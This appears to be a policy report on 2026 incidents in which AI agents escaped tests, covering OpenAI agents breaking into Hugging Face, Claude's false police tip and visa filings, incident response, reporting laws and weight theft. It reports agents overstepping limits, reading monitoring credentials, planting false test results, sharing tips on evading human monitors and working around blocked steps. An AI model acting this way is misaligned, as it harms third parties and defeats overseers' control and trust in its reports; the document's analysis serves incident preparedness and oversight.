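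The new rule needs to define "false positive". The alert on 27 June correctly reported that the agents were scanning the network, but staff thought this did not justify stopping a hacking test. Under the new rule, a tired responder could still let such a test continue by calling expected behaviour a false positive. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring a pause whenever the behaviour is real and outside the task, however harmless it looks.

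Much of the protocol was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it "will" clarify decision rights and "is developing" the triggers, and it named no office or deputy for any of the decisions. It was also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown is reasonable for internal tests, where a mistaken shutdown does little harm. But the agents read credentials for the monitoring tool on 19 July, so OpenAI would need to keep the shutdown system out of its agents' reach.

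Monitoring's computing needs will also test the company's commitment. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. Executives who reportedly resisted extra monitoring before the incident may be tempted to cut it back after a year without another incident.

In September OpenAI added a process for learning from less serious cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose them, and it came with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. Such a process would have given the team in late May an obvious place to report what it had seen.

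### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the July message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because much of the analysis depended on AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable.

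The researchers found that agents had planted false results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to see whether they could fool the system that scored their test. These attempts were small and easy to spot, and the researchers saw no successful tampering with the original records. But response teams rely on logs to work out where an agent has been, and a more careful agent might leave convincing false ones. Laboratories should keep a copy of the logs that agents cannot change.

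The researchers did not examine how well OpenAI responded. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a blog post with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agreement with OpenAI left out the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its investigation and repairs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in late May and the whole response from 19 July onwards. The 27 June alert fell within those dates, but the decision to let the run continue was out of scope because the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour.

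OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment for the work, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls. This unusually frank admission is a good argument for having investigators who do not need a company's invitation.

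OpenAI had outside help with the response. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that companies often use to keep findings confidential. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of who knew what on 27 June and 7 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a strong word, but the paper is right that the restrictions matter as much as the findings.

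Other critics think OpenAI should already have paused development. Days after the disclosure, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which the Preparedness Framework required a pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, and notes that it has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

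*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the terms used throughout the discussion. It argues that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" agents, and neglect the test environment and management's decisions, risk helping the company defend itself. The usual terms are not entirely misleading, because the agents did take actions that nobody had instructed. But people decided to run the tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart the tests on 7 July.

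By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. If they obtain the on-call messages from 27 June and the approval for the restart, they may find out whether the staff lacked the authority to stop the tests or had it and chose not to use it.

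## How Hugging Face, its suppliers and cloud hosts responded

Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were. The agents first ran commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July, and the last action its investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The company announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July and learned four days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

### Stopping an unidentified intruder

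The agents were hard to spot because they tried so many things. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical account it published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions, most of which failed and obscured the few that worked. An analyst looking at any one action might have seen only a minor oddity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its announcement of 16 July, the AI system it uses to sort through security data flagged the intrusion by connecting several weak signals.

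Hugging Face seems to have detected the attack quickly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. That would mean Hugging Face detected it on about 11 July, nine days before OpenAI recognised its own part in the attack. The alert may have taken longer to reach a person. Hugging Face lists, among its improvements since the attack, alerts that page a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend alerts had been slower.

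Responders closed the security holes the agents had used, removed their access and rebuilt the compromised machines. They replaced the credentials they knew the agents had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution. They also brought in outside forensic specialists.

According to OpenAI, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They might have been able to follow the response there, though no public evidence suggests that they did. A response team needs a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected systems, and its members need to know how to reach each other on it before an attack.

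The damage was limited. The agents accessed some records of search queries and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the hacking tests the agents were taking. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not yet know whether the agents had affected customers' data, and advised every user to replace their access tokens. This was sensible because users could protect themselves without waiting for the investigation to finish.

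Hugging Face also went to the police before it knew the source of the attack, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that the company contacted the FBI as well. Neither the police nor the FBI appears to have identified OpenAI as the source.

### The blocked investigation

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff first gave the logs to commercial AI models, which the *Journal* identified as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. A safeguard cannot determine from such commands alone whether the sender is responding to a break-in or preparing one.

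The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It is open-weight, which means its weights are published and users can run it on their own machines without going through a provider. GLM-5.2 helped the staff decode most of the agents' encrypted instructions. With AI, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

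Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on the company's website, makes the same recommendation, as does SANS. The advice is sound, although Hugging Face benefits when people use open models. Its staff already knew how to run a large model at short notice, whereas a hospital or a regional bank might have lost days. Hosted models can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to their safeguards. In June, US export controls took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

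A company preparing a local model should test it on old attack logs and make sure the night shift can start it. It should also check that its contracts allow the model, since some customers may object to a Chinese one.

Vetted access to the commercial models is another option. By 21 July, when the attack was over, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, which helps security teams use its models for defence. The arrangement was useful but came about ten days late.

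Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An attacker can claim to be a responder, and a model that explains attack commands to anyone who reports a break-in could help the attacker fix faulty ones. The July attack is also a reason to keep safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced them for the test in which its agents escaped.

Willison, a software developer who followed the incident closely, calls it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders. Attackers can already find models without safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers label "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Open-weight models are still some months behind the best hosted ones, so safeguards keep the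 most capable tools away from at least some attackers. Without that gap, safeguards would mostly get in the way of defenders. Vetted access preserves the benefit of safeguards, provided that a company can get approval before it needs the help.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July, made as a customer, put the two companies in contact about the right incident, but they do not appear to have compared evidence. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the enquiry to 16 July.)

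Three days later, almost by accident, the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the same account.

By then the discovery was of little use to Hugging Face, which had ended the attack a week earlier. Making it on 17 July could have helped OpenAI more, because some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July used keys and code left over from the earlier activity. If the two companies had compared evidence during their first conversation, OpenAI might have stopped the tests and removed that material in time.

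A shared contact list might have helped even sooner. Hugging Face had two clues to the intruder's origin. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the *Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of anything a human attacker could sell, and the company noted on 16 July that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a security-research tool. In hindsight, an AI agent that ignores valuable data and looks for the answers to a hacking test is probably taking that test. Few organisations run such tests on the most capable models, so with a contact list Hugging Face could have phoned all of them in an afternoon.

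If OpenAI had received that call on 11 July, it could have stopped the agents at their source, perhaps before they gained administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems. But the person who answered would have had to search the test logs and would have needed the authority to stop a run. Having a number to call might not have made a difference by itself, since on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had seen no need to stop the run.

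A clearing house could make such searches routine. A victim would send it the account names and internet addresses the intruder had used, along with scrambled versions of the stolen credentials that would show a match without revealing the password. Every laboratory would search its own logs for them and reply within, say, two hours. The victim would not have to guess which laboratory to call or know that the intruder was an AI agent. CISA already compares voluntary reports of AI security incidents with what it knows, so it could probably do this too, but the laboratories would have to agree in advance to search.

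AI laboratories may be reluctant to answer a victim's questions. On 31 July the head of Hugging Face said that companies behind such AI systems should be open to legal action, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. These are reasonable questions, but a laboratory that expects a lawsuit will want its lawyers to approve any answer to a victim, which delays the reply. Regulators could reduce the delay by promising to count a prompt and honest reply in the laboratory's favour.

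### The companies in between

JFrog makes Artifactory, the software behind the internal service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July, but two days later the agents got out through a different one. According to *Piratage Hugging Face* (Baba Aissa, 2026), JFrog published a notice on 27 July. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), although OpenAI says its models found some of them.

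Many other companies use Artifactory. Software suppliers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, because publicity would help attackers. Waiting is riskier when someone is already exploiting the flaw. A laboratory's report to a supplier should therefore state whether an agent has exploited the flaw and whether the laboratory has contained that agent, so that the supplier can judge whether to warn its other customers early.

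Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers ran a public web application for testing code, which OpenAI's agents used as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that this customer was a second victim, according to *Incroyable, Hugging Face n'était pas la seule victime de l'agent IA d'OpenAI* (Boero, 2026). The application did not require users to log in, and the agents took control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which it ran. Modal confirmed that its platform and the barriers between its customers had not been breached.

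Modal may have had little reason to notice anything, because the application existed to run other people's code and code from a stranger was normal. Hugging Face could see the attack coming from outside but could not shut off the source.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that container and based much of its later reconstruction on them. But a victim that takes such logs from someone else's machine without permission may be breaking the law. Hosting companies could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to preserve a machine's contents when a verified victim asks, and to decide later who may read them.

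OpenAI has not named "Organization 1", a platform for storing software files. One of the platform's users had accidentally exposed a credential, and from 9 to 13 July the agents used that user's account to store stolen credentials and attack material. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the platform beyond that account. It began to preserve and remove the publicly accessible files only after the alert on 19 July, almost a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Hugging Face had already made at least some of the stolen credentials useless by promptly replacing its own.

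### What a cloud provider can do

Cloud providers generally have the power to act quickly. Amazon's standard customer agreement allows it to suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Google Cloud's terms generally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its use policy before suspension, but Google may suspend immediately to protect its own services or other customers. Against agents as fast as those at Hugging Face, a provider would need to use its power to suspend immediately.

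| What a provider can usually do | What may prevent it or make it less useful |
|---|---|
| Suspend an account | An agent may already be using other accounts or other providers |
| Cut a machine off from the network | Somebody must identify the right machine, and the customer may depend on it |
| Preserve a copy of a machine's disk | A temporary machine may already be gone |
| Supply records of who started which machine, and when | They do not show what the customer's software was doing |

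Temporary machines complicated the response in July. Hugging Face described an attacker working through a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", isolated environments that each exist for a single task. A provider that suspended one sandbox would have done little to stop the attack, and the evidence inside could have disappeared when the sandbox closed.

Providers know who pays for an account, which machines it uses and for how long, and roughly how much data moves in and out. They usually don't inspect what runs on those machines, partly because customers pay them to keep it private. Detailed logs of a program's activity often exist only if the customer turned them on.

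Stolen credentials make incidents even harder to recognize. In late May, some of OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that six of its users had exposed, then used one of the tokens to create a small web application. To Hugging Face, this would probably have looked like ordinary user activity. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July attack.

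Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that computing providers could help enforce AI regulation by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. They note that providers can tell how much computing power a job has used, and whether it is training a model or running one, largely from information they already have. This would help find a large, unauthorised training run or a stolen model serving thousands of users. It would be much less useful against an agent like the one on Modal, because relaying commands takes very little computing power.

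Providers therefore depend on others to tell them about incidents, and their response teams mainly serve the account holder. The containment decision tree that Saul recommends to Amazon's customers works when the customer knows about the problem and wants to stop it. In July, Hugging Face or OpenAI would have had to warn the provider about an account that belonged to neither of them. The provider would also have had to consider that the caller might be lying, perhaps to take a competitor offline.

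No major cloud provider appears to have published a playbook for an AI control incident. Amazon's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* (2024) comes fairly close, with steps for customers to check who had access to an AI application, what changed and what the application could do on its own. But it is for customers investigating their own systems, and a provider also needs instructions for handling an urgent call about somebody else's account.

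Those instructions could be short. They would list the laboratories and government offices whose calls the provider will act on, describe how it will verify other callers, and name the employee on each shift who can approve a suspension. The first step should usually be to disconnect the machine from the network and keep its disk, because the provider can restore the connection within minutes if the caller was wrong.

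## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure and the deadlines for reporting

Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly, but other victims of AI agents did not. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Fortune (2026), none had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one. In cases like these, nobody can respond until the laboratory checks its own records and notifies the victim.

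Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes behaviour that Anthropic judged much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

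Anthropic found these events in late September, after a summer of searching old transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such searches are. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins disclosed in July. It missed a batch of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, and that batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, but a false statement on a web form would not have counted as that serious.

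### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

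That gap makes the event hard to classify. Under the federal guidance issued the same month, an event is a control incident only if an agent compromises limits that its operator imposed. An ordinary employee would have known not to send a false murder tip, but Anthropic could argue that Claude broke none of its limits unless the tip counts as "destructive".

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October about 20 visa applications submitted during another test. Anthropic had also briefed the White House by the time it published its report on 9 October. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. In a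 statement, the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. A playbook that required a first call within 48 hours of discovery would have saved a week. Saving the other ten weeks would have required better detection, such as logging every form Anthropic's agents submitted to a real website and having somebody read the list the next morning.

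Anthropic was right that the tip did little harm, but that was luck. The tip was marked as spam in police records and nobody forwarded it to detectives, neither of which was Anthropic's doing. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned somebody because of it. A laboratory that sets severity levels by what happened, and ignores what could easily have happened, will rate incidents too low when only luck prevented serious harm.

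One of the 20 visa applications dated from May, but Claude submitted the other 19 in August, after Anthropic had disclosed the first break-ins. The State Department processed none of them. If Anthropic had cut off live internet access for its tests on 30 July, it would probably have prevented those 19. But the break-ins happened because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet, so they did not obviously cast doubt on tests that were meant to be online. Still, a short pause to check what the other agents were doing would have been a modest precaution, and somebody should have had the authority to order one.

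In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. Anthropic was changing its training to make this less likely.

### When each clock starts

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives specific time limits where the AI Act's deadline is vague.

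| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline and start of the clock | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
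| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
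| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | From learning that the model was involved: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |

California's definition is narrow. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

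Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, the first in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could address a problem that can't be solved by reporting deadlines alone.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long a developer can take to discover an incident. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then. The rule also slightly favours companies that don't look for incidents. Anthropic read through millions of transcripts and got several weeks of bad headlines for it, while a rival that hadn't looked would have had nothing to report. Starting the deadline at the incident itself would be unfair, because developers can't report incidents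 they don't know about. It would make more sense to require laboratories to review the logs of any agent with internet access within a fixed time, perhaps a week, and have an auditor check that they do.

### Two events measured against the rules

None of these rules would have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. Nobody was hurt, and Claude was not trying to deceive Anthropic. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude of its generation, may well fall below that. The amended New York law follows California's approach. In Europe, the tip might have become a serious incident if the police had acted on it and violated somebody's rights, but a report would then have come too late to help that person.

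If the tip had counted as a reportable incident, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's by six days. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules would have required Anthropic to call the Philadelphia police, who complained that nobody had told them. Under the state laws, ordinary incident reports go to a state office, and under the EU's rules, reports go to regulators.

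OpenAI's July incident comes closer to requiring a report. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only California's deception trigger might apply. The relevant behaviour would be the agents' planted test results and their shared tips on hiding from human monitors. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because ExploitGym was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers and a prosecutor could disagree about whether the behaviour showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

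Even if every rule had applied and New York's law had already been in force, the deadline would have depended on which day counted as the day OpenAI discovered the incident.

| Possible start of the clock | What OpenAI's staff knew | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were exchanging messages and moving through the research network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
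| 5 July | Somebody had taken control of an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines had run from either of the earlier dates, OpenAI would have had to report to New York or Brussels before the attack on 11 July, but not to California. However, staff let the test continue on 27 June, so they probably would not have classified the behaviour as a critical safety incident. The realistic starting date is 20 July, and OpenAI went public a day later, sooner than any of the deadlines would have required.

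After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's AI task force announced that companies must report incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report.

### Models that never reach the market

European law is also hard to apply to the July incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is placed on the market, and the research model that did most of the hacking never was. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exemption puts the laboratories' tests outside the Act.

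The Act's wording supports this argument strongly for OpenAI's research model, but much less for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since October 2025. The Philadelphia tip falls outside the reporting duty because it did so little damage, while the Hugging Face attack may fall outside it because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. It could argue that the incidents were "testing in real world conditions", which the Act's exemption for early testing does not cover. But legislators probably meant deliberate field trials, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test environment, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that an accidental field trial also counts. It could also pursue the companies for poor risk assessment instead of late reporting. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*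 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The second approach looks more promising, because both companies sell powerful models in Europe and already have duties to assess and reduce their risks. It would also be more useful for emergency planning, since a regulator could reasonably ask whether a company that tests hacking agents has decided who may stop them. But the Commission would still have to connect a risk from an unreleased model to duties that cover released ones.

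The market rule is sensible for most research. Researchers should be able to test an unusual model without reporting to EU regulators, and an experiment that stays inside a laboratory harms nobody outside it. This reasoning no longer applies when the model breaks into another company's systems. Legislators could keep the exemption but require reporting as soon as an unreleased model affects a system that its developer does not own. Nearly all research would remain exempt, and the reporting duty would cover the models that developers understand least.

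The Commission has moved slowly. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

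On 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI's public disclosure, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. That pace is normal for an investigation that could end in a large fine, but the same process can't be expected to contain an agent.

### What the recipient can do

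A reporting requirement can start a response if the recipient has staff on duty and the power to act. Under American oil-spill law, for example, whoever is in charge of a leaking vessel or facility must immediately notify the federal government through a national centre that the Coast Guard staffs around the clock. The centre passes the report to the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, who can take over the response.

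California's SB 53 directs AI reports to Cal OES, which was one of the state agencies that helped build ICS. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes and has a 24-hour warning centre, but its AI duties under SB 53 are mostly clerical. It must set up a way to submit reports, review what developers send and publish an annual summary, and it may pass reports to other parts of government. The law does not allow it to stop a training run or order a cloud provider to suspend an account. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards.

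New York chose its financial regulator, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. It should therefore be good at following up on late or evasive reports. It has much less experience directing emergencies, and its AI office is new.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Those powers suit a dangerous product already on sale. If an unreleased agent had escaped onto somebody else's servers, the office would have no product to recall and would have to persuade the laboratory to end the run.

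So a developer could meet every deadline in the table without anybody taking charge. Shorter deadlines would not change this, and could make the response worse if they took the people who understand the incident away to write a legal document. A short phone call on the first day, followed by a written report, would be better. The official who answers should ask whether the agent is still running and whether the people it has affected know. Cal OES could start taking these calls without a new law, since its staff already take similar ones about chemical spills.

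### What reports are good for

Reporting helps more with the next incident than with the current one. Standing teams need to know how often alerts turn out to be serious, how long each step took and which contacts didn't answer the phone. Now that the Cyber Safety Review Board is gone, no federal body is responsible for collecting and publishing these facts from major incidents. Individual cases may also look trivial until someone compares them. Anthropic could identify persistence as the common cause of most of its October cases because it could examine them together, and a response team can monitor compliance with a rule against working around a blocked step.

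Better records might have helped OpenAI on 27 June. In January, a Claude model had broken into a real company's systems during a hacking test. If OpenAI's on-call staff had known about that case, they might have been less confident that the activity would stay contained, but Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August.

The state laws will produce few records of this kind because their reporting thresholds are so high. The false tip, the visa applications and probably all of Anthropic's break-ins fall below them. Developers would need somewhere to report minor cases and near-misses without risking a penalty, as American pilots have. Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from errors that hurt nobody, partly because a pilot who reports one promptly can usually avoid punishment. Cal OES must publish its first summary of AI incidents, anonymised, in 2027. The summary may be very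 short unless developers volunteer cases the law does not require them to report.

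## Stolen model weights: the first 72 hours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed between then and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a spy who has copied a model has good reason to keep quiet, the laboratory may never notice, and California's law counts stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

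*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

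Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies, which made the model a little harder to find. But the model was being shared over BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass it on, so no single company could stop it from spreading. Programmers soon had versions running on laptops. Takedown requests work when a copy is online and the company hosting it wants to obey the law. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy private, so a laboratory would have nobody to send a request to.

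Courts are slower still. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026, nearly four years after the copying began. He took technical documents, not weights, but prosecuting a weight theft would probably take just as long. A conviction may deter other insiders, but it can't stop a stolen model that is already running somewhere else.

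### How long copying takes

The time available for a response depends mainly on how fast data can leave the laboratory. RAND puts the weights of the most capable models in the terabytes. Copying one terabyte takes about 2 hours 13 minutes at 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second, and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the laboratory's equipment lets out only 10 gigabytes per day, it takes 100 days.

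For comparison, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes in July to stop the first runs after an alert. Its newer protocol allows about an hour.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied in 1 hour | Share copied in 5 hours 34 minutes | Share copied in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All | All | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 45% | All | All |
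| 10 gigabytes per day | 100 days | 0.04% | 0.2% | 3% |

At the highest speed, the thief would finish copying the weights before OpenAI's new protocol required anyone to act. With the daily limit, even the four days that OpenAI took to lock its research model's weights in July would have let a thief copy only 4% of the file, which is probably too little to run the model.

The calculation somewhat overstates the limit's protection. It assumes that the alert comes when the copying starts, that the limit covers every way out, and that nobody inside can turn it off. RAND's interviewees disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the disagreement may be about where the limit goes. Ten gigabytes is well over a billion words of text, which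 is plenty for a research team but too little for a service with many millions of users. A laboratory would need a strict limit on data leaving the storage that holds its weights and a different arrangement for the machines that answer customers.

### A theft, hour by hour

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a theft scenario in enough detail to plan around. An American laboratory has built a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and has paused its development for a few months because the laboratory's safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The state might lose control of these new models or use them to attack other countries.

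The response timetable below is illustrative; the paper does not give one. It starts with an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

| Time after the alert | Step | Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Suspicion | Block large transfers out of the weight storage | Nobody; the block is automatic |
| 30 minutes | Cutting access | Suspend every account that can read the weights | Duty security officer |
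| 2 hours | Confirmation | Treat the weights as stolen unless the logs rule it out | Incident commander |
| 3 hours | Notifying government | Call the FBI and CISA | Incident commander |
| 12 hours | Warning other companies | Send signs of the intrusion to other laboratories and cloud providers | Head of security, unless the FBI asks for a delay |
| 72 hours | Public notice | Announce which model has gone and what it can do | Chief executive, after consulting the government |
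| Days to weeks | Attribution | Name the thief | FBI and intelligence agencies assess; the White House decides whether to publish |

The suspicion might come from the government instead of the laboratory. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies have already found signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. Developers generally cannot see classified intelligence, so an official would need permission to pass on the warning, and the laboratory would need someone with a security clearance who is reachable at night. This would be the most valuable call in the sequence, because the laboratory could still lock the weights before anyone copied them.

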